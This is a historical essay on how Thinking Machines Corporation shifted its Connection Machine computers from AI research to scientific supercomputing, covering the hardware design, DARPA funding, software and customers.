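# Thinking Machines Corporation's shift from artificial intelligence to scientific supercomputing

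## The company and the AI computer it first built

Thinking Machines Corporation was an American computer maker, active from 1983 to 1994 and unrelated to Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that opened in 2025. It made the Connection Machines, a line of massively parallel computers, which divide one problem among hundreds or thousands of processors working at once. The founders intended the first, the CM-1, for artificial intelligence (AI) research. Within about six years, the company had dropped AI from its mission statement and was selling its machines mainly for scientific computing, the numerical simulation and analysis of physical systems such as fluids, rock layers or particles.

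The idea came from W. Daniel Hillis, who went to MIT to study the brain and soon moved to the AI Laboratory of Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. A university laboratory could not afford to build the machine Hillis had in mind, so he and Minsky decided to start a company. They found Sheryl Handler to run it. She had taken part in the start-up of a genetic-engineering firm and was good at making well-placed friends. One of her contacts led to William Paley, the founder of the broadcaster CBS. According to *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995), Hillis pitched the idea to Paley in jeans and a T-shirt, and Paley and other private investors eventually put in $16 million. The company opened in May 1983 in a dilapidated mansion outside Boston, without a business plan. In a brochure, it promised a truly intelligent machine, able to see, hear and speak, "a machine that will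 be proud of us."

### Why AI seemed to need a different computer

Much AI research in the early 1980s relied on symbolic processing, in which programs stored facts as words with links between them and reasoned by following the links. *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)* (Hillis, 1981), the first description of the new machine, starts from the problem that such programs slow down as they learn. An ordinary computer has one processor, which fetches items from memory one after another, so searches tend to take longer as a program stores more facts. Hillis wanted AI programs to use a few million facts, but those of the day used a few hundred and already took minutes to make decisions that should have taken seconds.

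Faster circuits would not close a gap of that size. Hillis calculated that a signal needs about a nanosecond to cross a computer six inches wide, and that a machine running at that pace would be less than a hundred times faster than existing ones.

Four years later, his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine* (Hillis, 1985), quantified the comparison with the brain. A brain has about 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at most a thousand times a second, which makes 10¹³ events a second. A large computer might have 10⁹ transistors, each switching up to 10⁹ times a second, which makes 10¹⁸. By that measure the computer should be far more capable, yet it could not describe in one sentence a picture that a person takes in at a glance. Hillis blamed the layout of the hardware. About 97 percent of the silicon in a large computer was memory, and almost all of it sat idle while the processor dealt with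 one item. Adding memory increased the waste. He proposed giving each small piece of memory its own processor.

Parallel hardware could supply speed but not the algorithms of thinking, which were the other half of the problem. Hillis acknowledged in the same pages that nobody yet fully understood them.

The 1981 memo includes a worked example of the kind of search he wanted to speed up. Imagine a network of facts with two sorts of link. One sort joins a thing to its color, so that "apple" links to "red". The other joins a thing to the broader kind it belongs to, so that "crab-apple" links to "apple". Nobody has entered a color for crab-apples. The task is to find everything red, including things whose color the program has to infer. If every item has its own processor, the search goes like this:

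1. "Red" sends a message back along its color links. Every item that receives it, such as apple or cherry, marks itself as red.
2. All the other colors do the same at the same moment. Any item that hears from one of them drops out of the search.
3. Each item marked red sends a message to the narrower kinds beneath it. Those still in the search mark themselves red and pass the message on.

The third step identifies crab-apple as red through its link to apple. It does not identify a variety with its own link to green as red, because the second step excluded that variety. The third step repeats until the messages reach the end of the longest chain of kinds, so the number of rounds depends on the length of that chain and very little on how many things the network contains. A serial computer would have to work through the items one by one.

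Each mark in this procedure is also a single binary digit, so a processor that handles one digit at a time is adequate for it. Such processors are small and cheap enough to build by the thousand. Hillis wrote that his machine was "not meant to be a general-purpose parallel computer."

### How the CM-1 worked

The finished CM-1 kept close to this plan, though with far fewer processors than the million Hillis had imagined. *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine*, by Tucker and Robertson of the company's staff, describes a full machine with 65,536 bit-serial processors (processors that take one binary digit at a time), sixteen to a chip. Each had 4K bits of memory, enough for 512 characters of text. In one cycle a processor read two bits from its memory and a third from a one-bit flag, and computed two new bits from them. Adding two 32-digit binary numbers therefore took about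 24 microseconds, which was slow, but all the processors could add at once, and together they performed about two billion additions a second.

An ordinary computer, the "front end", ran the user's program and fed instructions to the processors. Every processor carried out the same instruction on its own data, an arrangement called SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"). A flag in each processor determined whether that processor stored the result. In the search for red things, the instruction to pass on a mark would go to all 65,536 processors but take effect only in those that had a mark.

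Messages travelled over a network shaped like a hypercube, a cube extended to more than three dimensions. The 4,096 processor chips formed the corners of a twelve-dimensional cube, so each had a direct wire to twelve others and a message could reach any chip in at most twelve steps. The program could set up whatever pattern of links suited its data, which is why the computer was called the Connection Machine. In *The Connection Machines CM-1 and CM-2*, Thiel, who led the cabinet's design, credits the hypercube to the physicist Richard Feynman, who spent his summers at the company.

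Researchers programmed the machine mainly in \*Lisp, a parallel version of Lisp, which was the usual language of AI research. Thinking Machines' *Introduction to Data Level Parallelism* (1986) also names C\*, a parallel version of the general-purpose language C. The CM-1 had no Fortran, the language scientists used for most of their programs.

### What DARPA paid for

The company's most important backer was DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, which had paid for Hillis's early work at MIT. In October 1983 DARPA published its plan for Strategic Computing, a program to develop machine intelligence and the hardware to run it. Japan had announced a project for intelligent computers, the Fifth Generation, two years earlier. *Thinking Machines Corporation*, an MIT course report based on company papers and interviews with former staff, describes the American program as a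 response to Japan's and puts its planned budget at $600 million for the first five years.

According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of the program, DARPA wanted a vehicle that would drive itself, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, estimated that such software would need a thousandfold increase in computing power to keep up with events. He did not expect that increase to come from Cray Research, the leading American supercomputer maker, whose machines were designed for arithmetic on long rows of numbers.

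In February 1984 DARPA published a notice asking who could build parallel machines for the program. The notice was only meant to gather information, but one of the ninety-two replies led directly to a contract. Stephen Squires, the manager in charge of hardware, sat up all night with the proposal from Thinking Machines. DARPA agreed to pay $3 million over two years for a prototype with 16,384 processors, with an option for another $1.65 million for the full-sized machine. Taubes gives the contract as $4.5 million, presumably the same sum rounded down. If Roland and Shiman have the order right, the company then used the award to raise its $16 million from private investors.

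The contract also limited what the machine could do. DARPA barred its first parallel machines from having hardware for floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer stores a number as digits and an exponent, so that 2,400 becomes 2.4 × 10³. Most scientific programs depend on it because their quantities range from minute to enormous, but symbolic programs could mostly do without it. Roland and Shiman report that DARPA wanted to save money and to keep the projects focused on showing that parallel computing worked at all. They add that the agency had an unstated motive, which was to avoid alarming Cray and other supercomputer makers by appearing to sponsor a competitor. The CM-1's unfitness for science was therefore partly a condition of its funding and not solely a result of Hillis's enthusiasm for AI. Squires, however, required extra connections between distant processors so that the machine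 could handle more than the AI problems Hillis had designed it for.

Thinking Machines launched the CM-1 commercially in April 1986 and its successor, the CM-2, in April 1987. Published dates disagree, mostly because the company showed the CM-1 long before it sold one. Tucker and Robertson, writing from inside the company in 1988, give both launch dates and report that it demonstrated a prototype in May 1985 and had a full-sized machine by November. The company's own manuals fit these launch dates, with its introduction dated April 1986 and the *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) dated April 1987. Taubes puts the announcement of the CM-1 in May 1985 and that of the CM-2 in April 1986, and seems to have attached the first machine's launch to the second. Sources also disagree about the company's founding. Roland and Shiman put it in June 1983, and the Computer History Museum's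 *The Connection Machine* in 1982, but May 1983 is the better date, since both Taubes and the MIT report give it.

### Why so few AI laboratories bought one

The CM-1 was designed for AI researchers but often did not suit them. Its worst problem was memory, because each processor had only 4K bits, or 512 characters. The company promoted the machine for searching documents, with one document assigned to each processor, but few documents were that short. Gerald Salton of Cornell University tried text retrieval on the CM-1 and called the results "horrible". The same limit affected networks of facts, because any concept that needed more than 4K bits lost the advantage of having its own processor.

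Getting data in and out was also slow, because everything had to pass through the front-end computer. The original design included a fast input and output system, but the company did not build it until the CM-2.

The missing floating-point hardware mattered for AI too. Craig Stanfill, an engineer in the company's AI group, was working on programs that reason from memory by comparing a new case with stored ones and picking the nearest. He found that floating-point processors helped with the comparison. His finding undercuts the assumption behind the design, that AI needed symbolic rather than numerical computation. The floating-point units the company added to the CM-2 met a need that some of its AI staff shared with the scientists.

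The CM-1 also cost about $5 million, which few AI laboratories could pay. According to the MIT report *Thinking Machines Corporation*, university laboratories got theirs at a steep discount. Taubes counts seven machines sold, most of them with a subsidy from DARPA. Roland and Shiman count a dozen by the summer of 1987, about half bought by DARPA for its contractors. I would not rely heavily on either number, but the difference between them matters little here.

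By either count, the company had sold very few machines, and about half of them or more had depended on DARPA's money. *Fortune* magazine had forecast that the market for intelligent computers would be worth $500 billion by 1993. Hillis realized that no such market existed and that the company would need other customers while it tried to create one. His conclusion started a long argument among the staff.

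Better hardware and a lower price might have attracted more laboratories, but they would not have produced the thinking machine. One of Hillis's main reasons for the design was to retrieve common-sense knowledge, and years after the launch AI researchers had made no major advance on that problem. Hillis admitted to the MIT researchers that he had been "personally naive about how difficult common sense reasoning was." Minsky told them that most of his colleagues were not working on the problem because they did not think it was important. The CM-1 could follow links between facts very quickly, but researchers still had to work out which facts a program needs and how it should reason with them.

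Common-sense reasoning had needed new ideas, but Hillis later gave a different reason why another part of the program fell short. In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), he recalled that the company had also tried neural networks, programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples. Its demonstrations could recognize a hammer or a pair of pliers, but only crudely. The methods worked once researchers could run them thousands of times faster than the biggest Connection Machine allowed, so he thought the idea had been sound but the computer too weak.

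## How the machines were redesigned for numerical work

Hillis wrote in *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics* (1982), a physics journal article, that the purpose of his planned machine had "nothing to do with physics." By 1983, however, a physicist was calculating by hand how fast the machine would solve a physics problem.

### Physics without floating-point hardware

The physicist Richard Feynman spent the summer of 1983 at the company. According to Hillis, in *Richard Feynman and the Connection Machine* (1989), the young staff had no job ready for him and hurriedly asked him to advise on scientific uses of parallel computing. Feynman called that "a bunch of baloney" and wanted something real to do, so they had him analyze the network that carried messages between processors. He later returned to the scientific uses on his own initiative. Everyone at the company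 assumed that heavy numerical work required floating-point hardware, which the first machine would lack, and Feynman decided to check whether it did.

He chose quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, because he knew it in detail. To calculate with it, physicists divide a small region of space and time into a four-dimensional grid and put a matrix, a small table of numbers, on each link between neighboring points. They multiply the matrices around every loop in the grid and repeat this for a large sample of possible matrices. The number of loops grows as the fourth power of the grid's length, so doubling the length produces sixteen times as many. Each loop can be calculated independently, so 65,536 processors can work on them at once.

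Feynman made up a parallel version of BASIC, the only programming language he knew well, wrote the program in it, and worked through it by hand to estimate the running time. He concluded that the Connection Machine would outperform a computer that Caltech, his own university, was building specifically for quantum chromodynamics. From then on, by Hillis's account, he pushed the company toward numerical work.

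Hillis told the story from memory in a magazine for physicists, at a time when his company was selling computers to them. Physicists later ran quantum chromodynamics calculations on the CM-2, but they used floating-point units, so Feynman's estimate cannot be checked against their results.

In 1984 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who divided his time between Princeton and the company, suggested simulating fluids with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, each following a simple rule that depends on its neighbors. Feynman told the staff to explain the fluid version as a crowd of imaginary ball bearings, each moving at the same speed in one of six directions. In large numbers they flow much as a real fluid does. The six directions come from a hexagonal grid, which keeps the fluid from behaving differently along the grid lines, as it does on simpler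 grids. A bit-serial processor can easily handle such a cell, since it only has to record whether a particle is moving in each direction.

Wolfram's simulation produced a film of turbulent flow that got the whole staff excited about physical simulation. They began to plan hardware additions that the film had not needed, including floating-point arithmetic, so that the machine could run and display many kinds of simulation in real time. The MIT report *Thinking Machines Corporation* gives a slightly different account, in which a group of influential physicists recommended floating-point units for cellular automata. This reason is doubtful, because cellular automata do not need them. The physicists probably wanted to use ordinary numerical methods as well.

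### The workshop and the proposal

In the spring of 1986 the company held a workshop on scientific computing and floating-point arithmetic. In their report on it, Marsha Berger and Jill Mesirov pointed to the need for floating-point units that followed the IEEE standard, the industry's common number format. Managers at the workshop doubted that non-numerical techniques, presumably including Wolfram's, would solve scientists' problems.

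That August the company sent DARPA a proposal for a very large computer, with barely any mention of floating point. The design used standard microprocessors instead of bit-serial processors, and the company could have added mathematical coprocessors to them.

The MIT report treats the proposal as a product of the company's AI period and the workshop as part of the correction that followed, but its own bibliography dates the workshop before the proposal. Tucker and Robertson place the redesign of the CM-2's processor chip in late 1985 and early 1986, and the first working prototype at the end of 1986. By August the company must already have been building a bit-serial CM-2, so the microprocessor design was either a rival plan or a plan for a later machine. The company may also have played down floating point in the proposal to suit DARPA, which had barred floating-point hardware from the CM-1.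 The proposal is therefore weak evidence that the company still had no interest in numerical work.

### How the CM-2 handled floating-point numbers

The CM-2 kept the CM-1's 65,536 bit-serial processors and gave each of them sixteen times as much memory. The processors still added numbers one bit at a time, at about half a microsecond per bit. The *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* gives 21 microseconds for adding two 32-bit numbers, compared with 24 on the CM-1.

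Multiplication is much slower than addition because the processor has to go through all the columns again for every digit of the multiplier. Multiplying two 32-digit numbers takes about a thousand single-digit steps. Floating-point numbers require extra work even in addition, since the processor must give 2.4 × 10³ and 3.1 × 10¹ the same exponent before adding them. Chips that handle all 32 digits together can use faster procedures, but a bit-serial processor cannot, as Kahle, Douglas and colleagues acknowledge in their patent on the CM-2's solution, *Method and apparatus for interfacing bit-serial parallel processors to a coprocessor* (1992).

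The solution was to add floating-point chips from a manufacturer called Weitek. But the Connection Machine stored its numbers the wrong way round for them. Each processor kept the digits of its number one after another in its own memory, so in a single cycle 32 processors delivered 32 digits, each from a different number. A Weitek chip needed 32 digits of the same number. The company therefore designed a chip to go between them, the transposer, with grids of 32 by 32 cells that each held one digit. The principle is easier to see with four processors and four-digit numbers:

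| | Processor A (holds 5) | Processor B (holds 3) | Processor C (holds 12) | Processor D (holds 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cycle 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycle 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The digits arrive row by row. Once the grid is full, the transposer sends them out column by column, and each column is a complete number. The first column is 0101, which is 5 in binary.

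Each pair of processor chips held 32 processors and shared one transposer and one Weitek chip, so a machine with 65,536 processors had 2,048 floating-point units. More units would have sat idle, because 32 processors needed 32 cycles to deliver 32 numbers, and one Weitek chip could process the numbers as fast as they arrived. *An Assessment of the Connection Machine* (Schreiber, 1990), a critical review from a research institute at NASA's Ames center, found that even at this ratio the memory was too slow to keep the Weitek chips fully supplied with data.

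A floating-point instruction such as an addition went through five stages, each lasting about 32 cycles:

1. The first number of each pair goes from the processors' memories to the transposer.
2. The first numbers move on to the Weitek chip while the second numbers enter the transposer.
3. The second numbers move to the Weitek chip, which does the arithmetic.
4. The 32 results return to the transposer.
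5. The results return to memory.

Most programs had more items of data than the machine had processors, so each processor handled several. Processing N items one after another would have taken each processor 5N stages. Overlapping the stages reduced this to 3N + 2, so 32 items took 98 stages instead of 160. The factor of 3 remains because each calculation uses the memory three times, twice to fetch a number and once to store the result.

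The company advertised a more than twentyfold speedup over bit-serial floating-point arithmetic and 3.5 gigaflops for multiplying large matrices, but it sold the floating-point units as an option. Tucker and Robertson list the design team's goals as more memory, speed and reliability, easy manufacture, compatibility with the CM-1, and fast input and output, all of which any customer might have wanted. The team also replaced the CM-1's two-dimensional grid of links between neighboring processors with one that could have up to sixteen dimensions. Quantum chromodynamics required a four-dimensional grid, but the two engineers give flexibility and fewer cables as the reasons for the change.

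### The dispute over bit-serial processors

Hillis had argued for small processors in his thesis, but he now wanted 32-bit ones. Brewster Kahle, a chief architect of the CM-1, argued for keeping the small, bit-serial processors. The transposer allowed the company to keep them and still offer fast arithmetic.

The patent describes the advantages of bit-serial processors. They are simple, and therefore compact and easy to build. They can carry out any logical operation, whereas many floating-point chips could not efficiently perform even a basic one such as OR, and they store numbers of any length without wasting memory. The patent does not mention the brain or networks of facts, which had inspired the original design, among these advantages. *Thinking Machines Corporation* takes this as a sign that the engineers had begun to judge the same design by new standards. That may be right, but inventors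 write patents to establish technical merit, and this one dates from 1992, so it is uncertain evidence of how Kahle argued in 1986.

Schreiber thought the result was a poor compromise. He agreed that one-bit processors leave no hardware idle and are very efficient at logic and images. But they require problems to be divided into more pieces, and passing data through the transposer delayed every floating-point operation. He preferred processors of 4 to 16 bits and advised the company to design floating-point arithmetic into its chips from the start.

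### Why the company added Fortran

Scientists also needed Fortran, because they had large collections of Fortran programs, libraries of numerical routines and compilers that produced fast code. According to the MIT report, they would not consider a computer without Fortran. Many of Thinking Machines' staff saw the language as a relic and wanted to support only Lisp.

The company's version, CM Fortran, followed a draft of the next Fortran standard, in which one statement could act on an entire array, meaning a list or table of numbers. In older Fortran, a programmer who wanted to add two lists wrote a loop that added the first pair of numbers, then the second, and so on to the end. In CM Fortran the programmer wrote:

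`A = B + C`

The compiler put the first elements of all three arrays in one processor, the second elements in another, and so on. The machine then broadcast a single add instruction, and every processor added its own pair without exchanging data with the others.

Another statement restricted an operation to the elements that passed a test:

`WHERE (A .GE. 0) A = SQRT(A)`

This replaces every element that is zero or more with its square root and leaves the negative ones alone. The machine skipped the negative elements using the same flags that would have let it skip unmarked items in a search for red things, so a mechanism that suited AI served scientific programs without any change.

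A third statement, FORALL, selected elements by their position, such as those below the diagonal of a table. The MIT report describes it as the company's extension, but the company's manual traces it to an appendix of features that the standards committee had removed from the draft. The company had good reason to stay close to the draft, because scientists could then run their programs on any other computer that followed it.

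The manual of April 1987 describes CM Fortran in detail, but in 1990 Schreiber called its birth "slow and very painful." The compiler still could not handle functions that return arrays, and it had no interactive debugger. Researchers at Ames had written their simulations in \*Lisp, C\* and the machine's low-level instructions, and had only just begun to use Fortran. *QCD on the Connection Machine*, by physicists working on quantum chromodynamics, also describes a first program written entirely in \*Lisp. The plan for Fortran is good evidence of the customers the company wanted in 1987, but for about three years many of the scientists who used the machine had to work in a language made for AI.

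### From the CM-200 to the CM-5

The CM-2's low-level instruction set, Paris, was designed around the bit-serial processors, with the floating-point units as an accessory. For every floating-point operation, the machine fetched two numbers from memory, transposed them, did the arithmetic, transposed the result and stored it, even if the next operation needed that result immediately.

The physicists made their program much faster with a newer instruction set, CMIS, which bypassed the bit-serial processors and treated the machine as a collection of Weitek chips. CMIS stored each number across 32 processors, one bit in each, so that all the bits came out of memory together and didn't need transposing. It could also keep intermediate results in the Weitek chips. Rewriting the most demanding arithmetic made it faster, so communication between processors rose from 34 to 54 percent of the program's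 time. The physicists reduced this share to 30 percent by using more of the wires between the chips at once.

The company made a similar change for its customers in general with the CM-200. *The Thinking Machines Corp. CM-2* notes that the CM-200 still had bit-serial processors. But the staff rewrote the system software almost from scratch to "get the bit processors out of the way" (quoted in the MIT report), and performance rose three- to fivefold. A later company patent, *Massively parallel processor including transpose arrangement for serially transmitting bits of data* (Bromley, 1993), describes a machine in which the transposer had moved. Memory held complete numbers, and the transposer broke them into single bits only to send them between processors.

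*Thinking Machines Corporation* dates the CM-200 to 1989, which is probably too early. In June 1990 Schreiber still treated the CM-2 as the current machine and urged the company to stop relying on Paris. Thinking Machines' *The Connection Machine CM-5 Technical Summary* (1991) lists the CM-200 as a trademark, so a date between June 1990 and the summary's publication is more likely.

The company announced the CM-5 in October 1991. It used standard microprocessors, as the 1986 proposal had, and the company could replace them as better ones came out. It had no bit-serial processors. *Ultracomputers* (Bell, 1992) describes a machine with up to about 16,000 Sparc microprocessors, each connected to four vector processors. Vector processors do arithmetic on long rows of numbers, the specialty of Cray's supercomputers.

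The company also gave up the rule that every processor must carry out the same instruction. In a fluid simulation, the points at the edge of the grid often need different treatment from those inside. On a CM-2, the processors handling the inside points waited while those handling the edge points worked, and then the reverse. A CM-5 processor could go straight to the part of the program that applied to it, and had to wait for others only when they exchanged data. CM Fortran programs written for the CM-2 only had to be recompiled to run on the CM-5.

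Bell, a computer designer, wrote that the company abandoned the older approach because it suited only a few very large problems and was uneconomical for a normal mix of work. Bell was not neutral, since he had bet with Hillis on whether massively parallel computers would provide more computing than traditional supercomputers by 1995. But Schreiber, who considered the Connection Machine a breakthrough, also complained that at most four people could use a CM-2 at once. *The Network Architecture of the Connection Machine CM-5* (1992), the designers' own account, lists timesharing, protecting users from one another and reliability among their main concerns, all of which would matter to a busy computing center whatever its users were calculating.

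### Features that served both AI and science

The designs are weaker evidence of a turn to scientific computing than this sequence might suggest, because AI researchers wanted some of the same features. Craig Stanfill, who had found floating-point arithmetic useful in his AI work, looked for ways to speed it up by working around the bit-serial hardware. To make document searches faster, he also proposed hardware for indirect addressing, which lets a processor calculate where in its memory to look. The company adopted the idea for the CM-2, but did so to speed up the routing of information. Schreiber, who was concerned with scientific computing, then asked for a better version of indirect addressing.

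The CM-5's network was a tree instead of a hypercube. Howard Resnikoff, the research director and one of those who most wanted the company to stay with AI, had argued for a tree-structured machine years before.

The company also kept its AI languages when it added Fortran. The 1987 manual recommends a Lisp computer as the front end for tasks such as recognizing objects in pictures, and a VAX, a general-purpose minicomputer, for Fortran programs. A customer could connect both to one CM-2 and run them at the same time. The CM-5 still supported \*Lisp.

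Numerical work for AI went back to Feynman's first months at the company. Hillis recalled that Feynman worked out how to run a neural network devised by the physicist John Hopfield, using one processor for each artificial neuron and storing the strength of each connection as a number. The program needed logarithms, and Feynman was proudest of his method for calculating them. Any number between 1 and 2 is a product of factors of the form 1 + 2⁻ᵏ. For example, 1.875 is 1.5 × 1.25. A processor could find the factors by shifting and subtracting digits, then add up their logarithms from a short table that all the processors shared. The machine had no floating-point hardware, but the whole calculation took less time than a division.

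## Who bought the machines and who paid

AI researchers and scientists wanted many of the same features in a computer, so the company's customers show its direction better than its hardware does. Thinking Machines had sold about twenty machines by the end of 1988. In February 1990, *'Electronic Brain' Worthy of Name* (Garfinkel, 1990) reported that customers had more than fifty, at prices from $2 million to $10 million.

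### Seismic simulation for the oil industry

Oil companies search for oil by sending sound into the ground and recording the echoes from the rock layers. To interpret the echoes, they simulate how sound would travel through different arrangements of rock. These simulations took up much of the time on the largest supercomputers.

Mobil's research division and Thinking Machines wrote a program of this kind for the CM-2, which *Seismic modeling at 14 gigaflops on the connection machine* (1991) describes. It solves the acoustic wave equation. In two dimensions the equation is:

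∂²p/∂t² = c² (∂²p/∂x² + ∂²p/∂y²)

Here p is the pressure at a point, t is time, x and y give the position, and c is the speed of sound in the rock. The part in brackets measures how much the pressure at a point differs from the pressure around it. Higher pressure around the point pushes the pressure there up, and lower pressure pushes it down.

A computer cannot calculate the pressure everywhere, so the program covers the rock with a regular grid of points and moves time forward in small steps. With the points in a single line, the simplest rule for each one is:

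new = 2 × current − previous + k × (left + right − 2 × current)

"Left" and "right" are the current pressures at the two neighboring points, and k depends on the speed of sound, the length of the time step and the spacing of the grid. Suppose that k is ¼ and that the middle point starts with a pressure of 8, which it also had one step earlier:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
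|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 0.5 |

In the first step, point 2 rises to ¼ × (0 + 8 − 0) = 2. After the second step, the pulse has split into two, which move apart as sound waves do.

Each new value depends only on earlier values at the same point and its neighbors. Mora points out in *Seismic inversion using fine grain parallel computers* that the calculations for any one instant are therefore independent, so a machine with enough processors can do them all at once. Every point also follows the same formula, which suits a computer that gives all its processors the same instruction. Numbers travel only between neighbors, where the Connection Machine's links were fastest. A simulated wave would bounce off the edges of the grid, although real rock continues past them, so Mobil's program surrounded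 the grid with a "sponge", a border that absorbs the waves.

In 1989 the program ran at 6 gigaflops, or six billion floating-point operations a second, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for the fastest scientific or engineering program. A later version reached 14.1 gigaflops on 65,536 processors, including the time for reading and writing data. A special compiler for neighbor-to-neighbor calculations sped up communication between processors and kept the floating-point units busier. The 1991 paper credits this faster version with the 1989 prize, but the list of winners compiled by SC16 (2016), a supercomputing conference, gives 6 gigaflops for the prize and 14 for an honorable mention in 1990. Philip Emeagwali of the University of Michigan won the 1989 prize for performance per dollar with another oil program on a CM-2, a simulation of an underground reservoir.

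The Mobil result shows what the CM-2 could do on a problem that suited it very well, when its own makers wrote the program. Six of the eight winners in 1989 worked for Thinking Machines. Lumley and Biondi's *Kirchhoff 3-D prestack time migration on the Connection Machine* describes another seismic program, which ran at 400 megaflops (millions of operations a second) on a machine with about 8,000 processors. That is equivalent to just over 3 gigaflops on a full-sized machine, less than a quarter of the speed of Mobil's program. The gap shows how much a customer's results could vary, though it does not measure the programmers' skill, because the two programs used different methods.

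### Physics and the weapons laboratories

In 1989, physicists ran quantum chromodynamics, the problem Feynman had chosen for his estimate, at 500 to 1,000 megaflops on the CM-2. After they rewrote the slowest parts of their code, the CM-2 was the most powerful commercial machine for the subject from 1990 to 1992, according to *QCD on the Connection Machine*. The group that made the record runs called itself the Los Alamos collaboration, after the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

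Los Alamos was one of the company's most important customers. In *Windows on Computing*, a history by the laboratory's staff, Forslund, Slocomb and Agins (1994) recall that a CM-2 arrived in 1988 for trials on atmospheric effects and other fluid problems of interest to the weapons program. They describe it as a machine designed for AI, and it came without floating-point units. The laboratory's scientists worked with the company to install and test these units, then wrote the first successful fluid simulations for the machine. In 1989 the laboratory bought a CM-2 with 65,536 processors.

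Los Alamos National Laboratory added a CM-5 with 1,024 processors in 1992. A year later the machine topped the first TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest computers, at 59.7 gigaflops on a standard test. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* records that Thinking Machines had built five of the top ten. The CM-5's theoretical maximum was about 131 gigaflops, and some of the laboratory's programs reached 40 percent of it.

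The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020) explains that simulation then became the main way to check whether aging weapons would still work. This shift should have helped Thinking Machines, but by 1994 the laboratory had installed a massively parallel computer from Cray, whose older machines the Connection Machine was supposed to replace.

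The National Security Agency had a CM-5 with 512 processors. TOP500 dates it to 1993 and lists its use as classified. Military Embedded Systems, a trade publication, says the agency received a CM-5 in 1991, which may have been an earlier or smaller one. An NSA review from the mid-1990s judged that massively parallel computers could far outperform conventional supercomputers on some problems, but that on most others programmers fell well short of the hardware's potential, and that the system software was immature.

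### The machines DARPA placed

DARPA helped many customers get their machines. Its development contracts with Thinking Machines let the government buy early copies at a discount. DARPA could also arrange a purchase quickly, whereas under the normal federal rules a laboratory might wait two or three years, by which time the computer would be out of date. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated these placements. GAO's *High Performance Computing* (1993) lists 24 new Connection Machines: four CM-1s, seventeen of the CM-2 type and three CM-5s.

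| Kind of site | Sites | New machines |
|---|---|---|
| Navy laboratories | Naval Research Laboratory (3), Naval Ocean Systems Center (2), Naval Undersea Warfare Center (1) | 6 |
| Contractors and research institutes | Lockheed (2), SRI International (2), Science Applications International (1), The Analytical Sciences Corporation (1), Advanced Decision Systems (1) | 7 |
| Universities | Syracuse (2), Maryland (1), Southern California (1), Harvard (1) | 5 |
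| Government science and weapons research | NASA (2), Sandia National Laboratories (1), National Center for Atmospheric Research (1) | 4 |
| Other | DARPA itself (1), a network server (1) | 2 |

The list does not say what the sites did with their machines, and some of them, such as SRI International, were centers of AI research. Other records give more detail on the Naval Research Laboratory, which received one machine of each generation. Allen and Burns used the laboratory's computer to simulate seismic waves, with Navy funding (*Calculation of 3-Dimensional Synthetic Seismograms on the Connection Machine*, 1989). Young tested its CM-2 on the Livermore Loops, a standard set of numerical routines, and found that only a few needed major changes to run in CM Fortran (*Benchmarking the Connection Machine*, 1990). The laboratory had started with a CM-1, and by 1990 it was using its machines at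 least partly for numerical work.

DARPA did not always pay for the machines it placed. For the Naval Research Laboratory's CM-5, the Navy contributed $4.8 million and DARPA contributed only $100,000. NASA paid the full $4.6 million for its own CM-5.

### How HPCC changed what the money was for

The goal of Strategic Computing had been to build machines that could see, understand speech and make plans. The next federal program, High Performance Computing and Communications (HPCC), focused on simulations for "grand challenges" such as modeling the climate, working out how proteins fold and predicting earthquakes. These required enormous amounts of arithmetic but no artificial intelligence. The program's hardware goal was a teraflop computer, able to perform a trillion floating-point operations a second. DARPA, which had barred floating-point hardware from the CM-1, now measured success by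 the speed of floating-point arithmetic.

HPCC formally began in the 1992 fiscal year as a joint effort by nine agencies. Its budget for 1993 was about $800 million, of which DARPA had $275 million, the largest share. Much of the rest went to the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NASA, all of which ran large centers for scientific computing. Taubes attributes the new direction to the end of the cold war, which made military supercomputing less urgent. But the cold war ended too late to explain the start of the program, because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had published *A Research and Development Strategy for High Performance Computing* in 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

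Thinking Machines benefited early from HPCC. In November 1989 DARPA gave it a $12 million contract to develop a teraflop computer, and Intel received a similar one. But the company had held its workshop on scientific computing in 1986 and described its Fortran in 1987, so HPCC funded a change that was already under way.

### The dispute over subsidies

In August 1991 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DARPA had been favoring a few companies. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the story, critics said that research institutes got subsidized or even free machines, and got them faster, if they chose a favored supplier. Buyers of other machines had to manage on their own. Taubes puts the subsidies to Thinking Machines at $55 million, or 20 percent of its revenue since its founding.

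If $55 million was a fifth of the company's revenue, the total was $275 million, which is hard to reconcile with Taubes's other figures. He reports revenue of $45 million for 1989 and sales of about $65 million for 1990, and the company had sold only about twenty machines before then. The true share in August 1991 was probably more than a fifth. Taubes also says DARPA had subsidized 24 machines by that date, but the 24 on GAO's list include three CM-5s from late 1992 and early 1993.

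DARPA placed 44 machines for Intel, more than it placed for Thinking Machines, but Intel depended less on DARPA. Intel said in 1993 that it had installed nearly 400 systems, so DARPA had helped with about one in nine. DARPA's share of Thinking Machines' installations could have been as high as two in five in early 1990, when customers had just over fifty Connection Machines.

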